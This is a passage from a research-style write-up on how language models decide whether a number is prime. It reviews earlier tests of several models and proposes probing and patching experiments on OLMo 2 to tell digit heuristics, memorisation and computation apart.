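| 2^7 − 1 | 127 | prime | 5 |
| 2^13 − 1 | 8,191 | prime | 24 |
| 2^17 − 1 | 131,071 | prime | 72 |
| 2^19 − 1 | 524,287 | prime | 128 |
| 2^31 − 1 | 2,147,483,647 | prime | 4,792 |
| 2^11 − 1 | 2,047 | 23 | 9 |
| 2^23 − 1 | 8,388,607 | 47 | 15 |
| 2^27 − 1 | 134,217,727 | 7 | 4 |
| 2^29 − 1 | 536,870,911 | 233 | 51 |
| 2^37 − 1 | 137,438,953,471 | 223 | 48 |

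A model that relied on division would have rejected the lookalikes easily. It would reject 2^27 − 1 on reaching 7, the fourth prime, but would have to try 4,792 primes to confirm that 2^31 − 1 is prime. The models instead tended to be right about numbers that need many divisions and wrong about those that need few.

Some theory would also have helped with the lookalikes. If a divides p, then 2^a − 1 divides 2^p − 1, so 2^27 − 1 is a multiple of 2^3 − 1 = 7. When p is an odd prime, every prime factor of 2^p − 1 is one more than a multiple of 2p. The smallest candidate is therefore 23 for 2^11 − 1 and 47 for 2^23 − 1, and each is a factor.

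Memorisation explains the correct answers better. A model needs to have memorised only eight exponents (2, 3, 5, 7, 13, 17, 19 and 31) to recognise every Mersenne prime up to 2^31 − 1. But a model that used the whole list would also have rejected the exponents 11, 23, 27, 29 and 37. The errors on lookalikes suggest a looser association, in which the form 2^p − 1 itself prompts the answer "prime" because the two often appear together.

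The digit rule alone can't explain the pattern. All ten numbers pass it, which would account for the errors on lookalikes, but the long primes that the models often got wrong pass it too.

Several features of the test make the comparison less clear than it looks:

- **Size.** The largest Mersenne prime in the test has 10 digits, while the four long primes have 17 or more. There were no ordinary primes with 8 to 16 digits, so the test can't show how the models would have handled an obscure prime as large as 2^31 − 1.
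- **Notation.** The models saw the Mersenne numbers as short formulas and the other numbers as digits. They might have recognised "2^31 − 1" but not 2,147,483,647.
- **Order.** The five Mersenne primes came immediately before the five lookalikes in the same prompt. A model that had just answered "prime" five times may have simply continued.
- **Default answers.** Only about 1 in 123 integers near the 54-digit prime is prime, so "composite" is a sensible guess for a model that can't test such a number.

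The long primes weren't obscure either. Two are Fibonacci numbers, one is 32! − 1 (one less than the product of the integers from 1 to 32), and the longest is a Bell number, which counts the ways to divide 55 objects into groups. Rahman copied some of the long primes from Wikipedia. These numbers probably appeared in the models' training text, but surely much less often than 2^31 − 1. That fits the finding by Merullo and colleagues that models represent a fact more reliably when it appears often in the training text.

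Rahman and Mishra describe primality as a task that requires carrying out a known algorithm, and say the models did well on it. Their results on lookalikes suggest that the models were not consistently carrying out the algorithm.

### Yes/no questions in late 2025

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, December 2025) studied whether language models can predict each other's mistakes. Six models first answered 100 questions on mathematics and logic. The yes/no questions covered primality, divisibility and perfect squares. The published percentages imply that there were 34 of these and 66 questions with numeric answers.

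| Model | Yes/no questions correct | Numeric questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.2% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek R2 | 88.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.3% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 47.1% | 9.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 44.1% | 34.8% |

The four stronger models did worse on the yes/no questions than on the numeric ones, even though guessing would get about half of the yes/no questions right. DeepSeek R1 missed three yes/no questions but got every numeric question right, including questions such as the remainder when 11^332 is divided by 103.

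Primality questions may account for many of these misses. Todasco didn't score those questions separately or break the results down by size, but seven of the ten yes/no questions in the one round he printed were about primality. The numbers in those seven questions all pass the digit rule. Two of them have three digits, three have seven digits and two have eight digits.

The two weakest models scored slightly below the 50% that guessing would produce on the yes/no questions. In a later part of the study, other models bet on which answers would be right. After seeing results from earlier rounds, they learned to bet against Gemma and Haiku on large primes. This suggests Gemma and Haiku had particular trouble with large primes, though the study doesn't show whether they were using digit patterns or guessing.

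Todasco told the models to answer with very little text, but several had hidden reasoning switched on, so they could have written pages of division before giving their short answers.

### Remainders that are nearly right

Forcing an immediate answer better shows what a model can compute in one pass. *Does 1025 modulo 57 equal 59?*, a post from the winter of 2025–26, describes such a test of the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 on every number from 970 to 1,025. For each number, the model was told to reply with only the remainder modulo 57.

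GPT-4.1 did better on the smaller numbers. When its most likely answer was wrong, it was usually off by one, two or three. For 1,025 modulo 57, it gave 59 a probability of 53% and 58 a probability of 46%. The correct answer is 56, the largest possible remainder modulo 57. The model's most likely answer usually had a probability above 80%, so its confidence didn't indicate whether the answer was correct.

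GPT-4.1 may have been estimating a subtraction. Because 969 is 17 × 57, the right answer for every number in the test is the number minus 969. For 1,018, the model's most likely answer was 52 instead of 49. Subtracting 966 would produce both that answer and the 59 it gave for 1,025. The small errors suggest an approximate calculation rather than a random guess, but two examples can't establish the method.

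An approximate remainder is almost useless for testing primality, because p divides n only if the remainder is exactly 0. If a model's answers can be off by up to three in either direction, then when it answers 0 modulo 57, the true remainder could be any of seven values, and 57 is a divisor for only one of them. With a divisor of 7, errors of that size would cover every possible remainder, so the answer wouldn't rule any of them out.

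The range also happened to contain no multiple of 57, the most relevant case, because it starts just after 969 and stops just before 1,026. The test therefore can't rule out that GPT-4.1 recognises exact multiples more reliably than it computes other remainders, perhaps because it has seen the multiples in multiplication tables.

A reader of the post reported a similar error in Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model. Its most likely answer for 15 mod 7 was 8, and its second most likely was the correct answer, 1. Subtracting 7 once from 15 gives 8, so the model may have stopped one subtraction too early.

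### What newer models can do without written steps

More recent models can do a substantial amount of mathematics without writing any reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, an experiment posted by late December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems this way.

Adding irrelevant text before the answer, such as "Filler: 1 2 3", raised the score to 51%. Earlier experiments found no such benefit in models released before 2024. The improvement fits the theoretical work on filler tokens, so a test of direct answers has to control any text between the question and the answer, including written reasoning.

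Models have also improved at exact multiplication, which matters because fast primality tests consist mostly of multiplications and remainders. The informal test *LLM Mental Math* gives each model seven products to work out, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, and repeats each one five times. In the update of 15 June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, while GPT-5.4 Mini got 30. These products use simple runs of digits that often appear in examples, so a model could have memorised some of them. A model with hidden reasoning could also have written out the long multiplication.

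Reasoning made a large difference in a more systematic test, though the test didn't include primality. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, August 2026) reports scores for basic number tasks such as arithmetic, comparing sizes and picking out digits. The table gives the share of answers that were exactly right.

| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
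| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal thinking | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high thinking | 86.4% | 85.0% |

With more thinking, Gemini 3 improved by nearly 22 points on longer numbers but lost 6 points on shorter ones. Most of the improvement was on tasks that require a procedure, such as arithmetic, where accuracy on longer numbers rose by 29 points. On tasks that mainly require reading or comparing numbers, it rose by 9 points.

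The minimal setting doesn't show what Gemini 3 can do in one pass, though. The model used no hidden thinking tokens, but its visible replies averaged 169 tokens, compared with 38 in the high setting. It may have moved some of its working into the reply.

None of these three tests measured direct answers about primality. Developers have released stronger models since, so the scores are best treated as a lower bound on what current models can do. The scores also make it unsafe to assume that current models rely only on the digit rule when they answer directly, because a model that can solve competition problems without writing anything down might well be able to test a few small divisors the same way.

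When a model writes out its steps, the main limit is length. In the high setting, Gemini 3 used about 6,100 thinking tokens per question. At 15 tokens per step, the 400 or so steps for 123,457 would take about 6,000 tokens. Trial division of a prime near a trillion would take roughly 14 million, so a model would need to use a faster test or run code. For numbers below two trillion, Miller's test always gives the right answer with the bases 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, which takes about 200 squarings of numbers with up to 13 digits. A model that multiplies reliably could write that out, and it would need only the digits from its initial representation of the number.

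## An experiment that would separate the three explanations

A model can work out whether a number is prime by writing out the steps, so the proposed experiment requires immediate answers and records hidden states before the model writes anything.

The experiment uses the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a public system that traces the outputs of OLMo models back to their full training text, so researchers can check what that text contains about any number. OLMo 2 took its vocabulary and its rules for splitting text from the tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). GPT-style tokenizers group digits in threes from the left, as Dutulescu and colleagues note. Written without a comma, 123,457 becomes 123 and 457, and numbers with 3, 6, 9 or 12 digits split evenly into blocks of three.

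### Pairs of numbers

| Digits | Tokens | Primes of that length | Largest possible smallest factor of a composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 143 | 31 |
| 6 | 2 | 68,906 | 997 |
| 9 | 3 | 45 million | 31,607 |
| 12 | 4 | 33 billion | 999,983 |

All the numbers pass the digit rule. The composites fall into four groups by smallest prime factor:

- 7 to 13, such as 123,487 (7 × 13 × 23 × 59)
- 17 to 31, such as 123,811 (17 × 7,283)
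- 101 to 293, such as 123,523 (101 × 1,223)
- semiprimes with two large factors, such as 123,197 (349 × 353)

In the last group, both factors are above 300 for six-digit numbers, above 10,000 for nine-digit numbers and above 300,000 for twelve-digit numbers. This group has roughly 16,000 six-digit composites, and the other groups have more. Only 97 three-digit composites pass the digit rule, 70 in the first group and 27 in the second, so researchers would test all of them and treat the results as a rough guide.

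The experiment pairs each composite with a prime that has the same last three digits and similar first digits. For example, 123,487 can be paired with the prime 121,487. Both numbers end in the token 487, so a model can't use that token to tell which one is prime.

The model then has to say immediately whether each number is prime or composite. Its score for a number n is

s(n) = log P("prime") − log P("composite"),

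averaged over both orders of the two options. A pair counts as correct if the prime gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50%. A default answer raises or lowers both scores together and leaves the result unchanged, which avoids the problem that confused the debate about GPT-4.

### What accuracy by smallest factor reveals

A model that divides only by 7, 11 and 13 cannot distinguish a composite whose smallest prime factor is 17 from a prime. Accuracy in each group therefore shows roughly the largest prime the model divides by. The table gives the expected share of correct pairs for six-digit numbers.

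| Divisors the model tests beyond 2, 3 and 5 | 7 to 13 | 17 to 31 | 101 to 293 | Two large factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 7, 11 and 13 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All primes up to 31 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| All primes up to 293 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| All primes up to the square root | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Real results will be less clear-cut. If a model detects a fraction r of the composites in a group, never rejects a prime and guesses on the remaining pairs, it gets (1 + r)/2 of the pairs right. A score of 80% would mean it detects 60% of the composites.

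The order in which divisors appear is also informative. With three-digit tokens, 7, 11 and 13 have a shortcut because they divide 1,001. The prime 37 also has one because it divides 999, so a model can test for it by adding the three-digit blocks. For 123,691 (37 × 3,343), the sum is 123 + 691 = 814, which is 22 × 37. Adding a small group of composites whose smallest prime factor is 37 would therefore separate two kinds of partial computation. A model that combines blocks might do better on 37 than on 17, while one that tries the primes in order would not.

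Pseudoprimes, composites that pass a fast test for primes, could reveal whether a model uses such a test. Fermat's test, a simpler relative of Miller's, raises 2 to the power n − 1 and checks whether the remainder modulo n is 1. Every odd prime passes. The composite 341 = 11 × 31 also passes, because 2^10 = 1,024 = 3 × 341 + 1 has remainder 1, and so does 2^340, which is a power of 2^10. A model that tests divisors up to 11 would reject 341, while a model that had learned something like Fermat's test would accept it.

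The better-known 561 (3 × 11 × 17) passes Fermat's test with every base that shares no factor with it, but its digit sum is 12, so the digit rule rejects it. A six-digit number of the same kind, 294,409 (37 × 73 × 109), is more useful because it passes the digit rule. Just 167 six-digit composites pass Fermat's test with base 2, so they can only supplement the main groups. The numbers 341 and 561 often appear as examples in texts about primes, so they are a good check for the loose association that seemed to cause models' errors on Mersenne lookalikes.

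### Counting what the model has read

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that makes it practical to count how often each of tens of thousands of numbers occurs in a text. The engine sorts the positions in the text alphabetically by what follows them, so all occurrences of 123457 end up next to one another. It then finds the first and last occurrences and calculates the count from their places in the sorted list. Each count took less than 20 milliseconds on a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens.

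Infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the manual for the public version, lists an index for OLMo 2 13B with 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. This index is a better choice than a similar one. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counted phrases in an older collection, Dolma v1.7, as a stand-in for OLMo 2's data, and had to describe the rates as approximate. The full index also has about 35 billion more tokens than the main pretraining text alone, and later training stages can contain a lot of mathematics. In the successor model's middle stage, for example, four sources of synthetic maths text make up about 8.5 billion of the 100 billion tokens (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

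Three details could spoil the counts:

- **Longer numbers.** The index uses Llama 2's tokenizer, which splits numbers into single digits, so a search for 123457 can also find 1234570. Subtracting the counts for the ten strings from 1234570 to 1234579 fixes this. infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* describes a related engine that searches by character, which lets researchers specify the space or punctuation on either side. It covers DCLM-baseline, the web collection that supplies most of OLMo 2's pretraining text.
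- **The word "prime".** infini-gram can count how often two terms occur within up to 1,000 tokens of each other. But when a term is very common, it checks only a random sample of the documents containing it. A search for "123457 AND prime" could easily return zero by mistake. It is safer to retrieve every document that contains the number and look for "prime" there, excluding phrases such as "prime minister" and recording "not prime" separately.
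- **Lists.** In a long list of primes, the heading may be tens of thousands of tokens away from the number. Researchers would also need to count how often a number appears between the previous prime and the next one.

With these counts, researchers can compare numbers of the same length and smallest-factor group that differ in exposure. A regression would predict s(n) from the total count, the count of statements about primality and the count of appearances in lists. Researchers should also match primes and composites on total count, since primes were more frequent in the integer sequences.

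### Numbers the model has never seen

There are 900 billion twelve-digit numbers. Writing one takes twelve of Llama 2's single-digit tokens, so 4.6 trillion tokens could hold at most 384 billion of them. Even if the training text consisted entirely of different twelve-digit numbers, 57% would be missing.

Almost all twelve-digit numbers are missing from the training text. Even if one token in every thousand began a twelve-digit number, which is surely far too many, the text would contain 4.6 billion of them, an average of 0.005 occurrences for each possible number. A number drawn at random would therefore be absent with a probability of at least 99.5%. At the same rate, each nine-digit number would occur about 5 times on average, and each six-digit number about 5,000 times. A search of the index would find the few twelve-digit numbers that do appear. If a model beats 50% on random twelve-digit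 pairs, it can't be recalling those particular numbers.

### The ends of published lists

If a model relies on memory, its accuracy should also drop where common lists of primes end. The 10,000th prime is 104,729 and the next is 104,743. A model that learned from lists of the first 10,000 primes might identify 104,729 as prime but not 104,743, although the two are equally hard to test by division.

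Researchers would compare the scores of the 408 six-digit primes up to 104,729 with those of the next 408 primes. All of these numbers have six digits, and trial division needs 65 to 67 primes for each, so neither the digit explanation nor the computation explanation predicts a sudden change. The memory explanation predicts a drop in s(n) for primes but not for nearby composites.

The millionth prime, 15,485,863, provides a second edge. The thousand primes below it and the thousand above it together span only about 0.2% of its size. Because these numbers have eight digits, they end in a two-digit token, so researchers should compare them only with one another.

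Other lists continue past both edges, so the first step is to check that the corpus counts drop there. If they don't, a smooth result is not evidence for or against memory.

### Planting false statements

Counts can only show a correlation, but training a small model could show cause and effect. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, presents five open models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with their training data, code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs.

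Researchers could choose 2,000 six-digit primes and 2,000 composites with two large factors. For half of each group, they could add 1,000 statements per number to the pretraining text that the number is prime. At ten tokens per statement, this would add 20 million tokens, or 0.005% of the smallest model's pretraining text. If the model answers from memory, it should call the composites with added statements prime more often than the other composites. A model this small may be unable to compute much, so the experiment would show how strongly exposure can affect answers, but not what larger models do.

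### Training probes on one group and testing them on another

For the probes, researchers would record hidden states at every layer, both at the number's last token and at the end of the question. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) points out that a model can treat digits such as 911 as a number or as a string, depending on context. Each number should therefore appear in a question about primality and in an unrelated sentence.

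A probe trained on primes and multiples of 7, 11 and 13 might learn only to detect those divisors, so it should also be tested on whether it separates primes from composites in the other groups. Training on each group in turn and testing on all four gives sixteen results. A general representation of primality should produce high scores in all sixteen. If the model encodes only a few remainders, the probe will work within the first group and fail on the others. Even this result would go beyond most of what Fu and colleagues found, because their probes for remainders modulo 7 mostly performed at chance, even for single-token numbers up to 999.

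OLMo 2 13B's hidden states have 5,120 components, enough for a linear probe to fit arbitrary labels on about 10,000 numbers. Each probe's training set should therefore contain at least 20,000 numbers, half of them prime, and the test set should contain no numbers used in training.

Holding out whole size ranges shows whether the probe depends on training examples of similar size. But a change in length can alter hidden states for reasons unrelated to primality. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) studied distortions at the boundaries between one, two and three digits, where Gemma and Qwen also need an extra token. OLMo 2 needs a second token at 1,000 and a third at 1,000,000. It makes sense to train on numbers from 100,000 to 499,999 and test on those from 500,000 to 999,999, which all have six digits and two tokens, before trying nine or twelve digits.

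### What a linear probe can learn from digits alone

The same probe should also run on the raw digits, with ten inputs for each position to show which digit is there. Its score for a number is a sum of separate contributions:

score = b + w₁(d₁) + w₂(d₂) + … + w_k(d_k).

A probe of this form can easily express the last-digit rule by giving a positive weight to 1, 3, 7 and 9 in the last position, a negative weight to the other digits there, and no weight to anything else.

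The digit-sum rule doesn't fit. Take the composites 111 (3 × 37) and 201 (3 × 67) and the primes 101 and 211. Each pair has a 1 and a 2 in the hundreds place, a 0 and a 1 in the tens place, and two 1s in the units place. Whatever the weights are,

score(111) + score(201) = score(101) + score(211).

To classify all four correctly, a probe would need both scores on the left to be negative and both on the right to be positive, which is impossible. The remainder modulo 3 depends on how the digits combine, but a linear probe treats each digit separately.

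A hidden-state probe that recognises multiples of 3 therefore relies on information added by the model's embeddings or layers. On the digit-matched pairs, neither part of the digit rule helps, so the raw-digit probe should score about 50%. A higher score would mean the matching is flawed.

An untrained copy of OLMo 2 with random weights provides another baseline, as in Gomezjurado Gonzalez's experiments.

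### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word a fixed random label and trained the probe to predict it. They call the difference between accuracy on the real task and on this control *selectivity*. On parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success was much weaker evidence about the language model. Reducing the network to ten hidden units lowered its control score to 80.6% and hardly affected its real score, so the smaller network is a reasonable second probe for primality.

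The control needs a change to work for numbers. A probe can learn random labels only for items in its training set, so it would score 50% on new numbers regardless of its capacity. The random labels must therefore be assigned to something that appears in both the training and test sets. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) solved a similar problem by giving the same random label to all hidden states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. In a second control, it shuffled the real labels among states at the same position.

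For primality, each three-digit ending could get a random label shared by all numbers with that ending. The probe's score on these labels would show how easily it can memorise the last token. Shuffling the real labels among numbers with the same ending should reduce the score to 50%, and a higher score would suggest that information had leaked from the training set to the test set.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal system for a control task is one that purely memorises, so the task looks nothing like natural language. This objection is a good reason not to rely on selectivity alone.

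### Whether hidden states add anything

A probe should also beat a classifier that uses everything researchers can measure without looking inside the model. Recent work on predicting whether a model's answer will be correct shows that this comparison can easily make a promising result look weaker. The usual measure is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

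In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by 2.4 percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that on one task, knowing which item a question was about gave an AUROC of 0.98. Adding hidden states to the full baseline for the same model raised the score by 0.0016.

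*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a gain of 0.095 on 599 logic questions. The gain fell to 0.032, with a confidence interval that included zero, once the baseline included question difficulty. Kirin also traced part of an earlier success to related examples appearing in both the training and test sets. A primality experiment must therefore keep all sentences about the same number in the same set.

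The baseline for predicting primality would include the number's length, first and last digits, digit sum and three exposure counts. A second baseline would add the number's remainders modulo 7, 11 and 13. If the hidden states predict primality better than the first baseline but not the second, the model has probably computed only divisibility by a few small primes.

A sufficiently flexible probe could do the division itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) reports probes that recovered the first digit of three-digit sums from Gemma 2 2B with more than 90% accuracy, even when the model answered wrongly. At the fifth layer, probes could already read the digits of the numbers being added, mostly with at least 95% accuracy, but they could read the sum reliably only in much deeper layers, so they were probably not doing the addition themselves.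 Similarly, if probes could read the digits of 123,487 in early layers but its primality only in later ones, they would probably not be doing the division themselves.

### The same number in another form

Digit cues change when the notation changes, but primality doesn't. Researchers would present the same numbers in several forms:

| Form | Prime | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal | 123457 | 123487 |
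| Sum | 61728 + 61729 | 61743 + 61744 |
| Base 16 | 1E241 | 1E25F |
| Base 7 | 1022635 | 1023010 |

The experimenters would also write the numbers in words and in base 7. Base 7 is especially useful because multiples of 7 end in 0. A model that applied decimal last-digit rules to base 7 would classify 1022635 as composite because it ends in 5, although the number is prime. It would correctly classify 1023010 as composite because it ends in 0.

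A wrong answer might only mean that the model can't read the notation. Yuchi and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 got only 53.4% of comparisons between different notations right, and 87.8% after fine-tuning. The test should therefore include only forms that the model can convert to decimal in a separate question, and researchers should also probe the hidden states. Numbers written in words may not be harder for models, since most text-embedding models in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) did slightly better with numbers of up to four digits when they were written that way.

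A probe fitted to numerals could fail on number words that carry the same information. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) compared models' representations of numbers reached through text or images and through different operations, and could match these representations by rotating and rescaling them. Researchers should try fitting such a rotation on one set of numbers before testing the probe on another.

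### Swapping hidden states

Suppose the model correctly classifies 123,457 as prime and 123,487 as composite. The two numbers share their first token, so researchers can replace the hidden state at the token 457 with the one from the token 487 and let the forward pass continue. If the answer changes to "composite", the inserted state contained whatever information the model used to answer.

That alone doesn't show that the inserted state represented primality, because the state also carries the digits 487, and later layers could still work out the answer from them. In a late layer, the state at the end of the question may contain little more than the word the model is about to write. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) found, in experiments that included OLMo 2 13B, that swaps had an effect at the relevant word in earlier layers and at the final token in later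 ones. The swap is most useful for finding the layers in between.

A narrower intervention changes only what the probe reads. If h is the hidden state for 123,457, g is the one for 123,487 and w is the probe's weight vector, the new state is

h′ = h + [(w·g − w·h)/(w·w)] w.

The probe now gives h′ the same score as g, while everything at right angles to w stays the same. Researchers should then ask the model for the number's last three digits and whether the number is prime. If it still answers 457 but now calls the number composite, that judgment probably depends on something close to primality.

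The pair 121,487 and 123,487 provides another check. Both numbers end in the same token, so swapping that token's embedding does nothing, and any effect of a swap at a later layer must come from information the model has moved there from the first token.

Published studies suggest several controls:

- *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) chose the layers on separate questions, swapped in both directions, and compared the effects with random changes of the same size.
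- *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) also replaced a state with itself, patched unrelated parts of the prompt, and used states from the wrong problem. For primality, the last control could be a swap between two primes, which should leave the answer unchanged.
- In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), the control was an equal number of randomly chosen units in each layer.

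One pair could give a misleading result by chance, so the test needs several hundred pairs that the model already answers correctly. It should include unseen twelve-digit numbers if the model gets enough of them right, because intervening on a remembered label for 123,457 could have the same effect as intervening on a computed one.

### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Digit patterns | Memory | A few divisors | Full division |
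|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit-matched pairs | 50% | Above 50% for familiar numbers | Above 50% | Near 100% |
| Smallest prime factor | No effect | No effect at equal exposure | Sharp drop after the last divisor tested | No effect |
| Exposure at equal size | No effect | Accuracy rises | No effect | No effect |
| End of a published list | No step | Scores for primes drop | No step | No step |
| Random twelve-digit pairs | 50% | 50% | Above 50% only for small factors | Near 100% |
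| Probe tested on a new factor group | 50% | Works for familiar numbers | Works only for divisors tested | Works for all groups |
| Another notation | Answers follow the new last digits | Fails in unfamiliar forms | Same divisors detected if the model can convert | Same answers if the model can convert |
| Shift along the probe's direction | No effect on matched pairs | Answer changes for familiar numbers | Answer changes where a tested factor matters | Answer changes for unseen numbers too |

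The last column assumes that the model has enough capacity for the numbers being tested. A model might check every necessary divisor for six-digit numbers but only some of them for twelve-digit numbers. A model that mixes methods would match different columns for different numbers.

### How many numbers the test needs

The main comparison is between pair accuracy in two factor groups. If both are near 50%, the number of pairs needed in each group to detect a difference d is about

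N = 2 × 0.25 × (z₁ + z₂)²/d².

Here z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm and z₂ the chance of finding a real difference. For a five-point difference, the usual 5% risk and an 80% chance of finding it, z₁ is 1.96, z₂ is 0.84 and N is about 1,570. But the experiment involves many comparisons, and allowing for 20 of them raises z₁ to 3.02 and N to about 3,000.

Four groups at six, nine and twelve digits give 36,000 pairs, or 72,000 numbers, plus the 240 three-digit ones. Counting both the plain spelling and the one with a comma, with the corrections for longer numbers, would take about nine hours at 20 milliseconds per search. The list-edge tests are less sensitive. If researchers turn the scores into yes/no answers, they can detect a difference of about ten percentage points with 408 primes on each side, or about six with a thousand.

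### Objections

In a sense, the digit and computation explanations are the same, since every property of a number, including whether 7 divides it, depends on its digits. They differ in how much of the number the model has to combine. The experiment doesn't need a sharp boundary between them, because it measures which divisors affect the answer. Finding that 7, 11 and 13 affect it but 17 doesn't would be informative whether researchers called that digit use or computation.

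A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the information might be encoded non-linearly, in another layer, or available only after a different prompt. Sun and colleagues' simplest probe, which predicted a digit as a single number on a line, failed, but one that read an angle succeeded. To reduce the risk of missing information in this way, researchers can fine-tune a copy of OLMo 2 to give remainders modulo 7 as a positive control, confirm that it has learned to do so, and check that their probes and swaps detect the change. If they don't, the same methods' failure on the original model is only weak evidence that it lacks the information.

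OLMo 2 also has only one tokenizer. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that models with single-digit tokens learn a different arithmetic task from models with multi-digit tokens, because single-digit models can compute the later digits of an answer in later forward passes. Repeating the probes on a Qwen model, which reads digits separately, would show whether OLMo 2's three-digit tokens matter, although the same counts can't be done on Qwen's training text.

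The most serious practical objection is that OLMo 2 is much weaker than the best current models, so a negative result might be weak evidence about them. The probes and swaps require access to a model's internals, but researchers can run the twelve-digit test on any model that answers without hidden reasoning or tools. If the developer doesn't release probabilities, researchers can show the model both members of a pair, ask which one is prime, and then ask again with the order reversed. They don't need to see the training data either, because even with ten times as much text as OLMo 2 had, and the same overestimate of the share of twelve-digit numbers, a random twelve-digit number would appear only 0.05 times on average.
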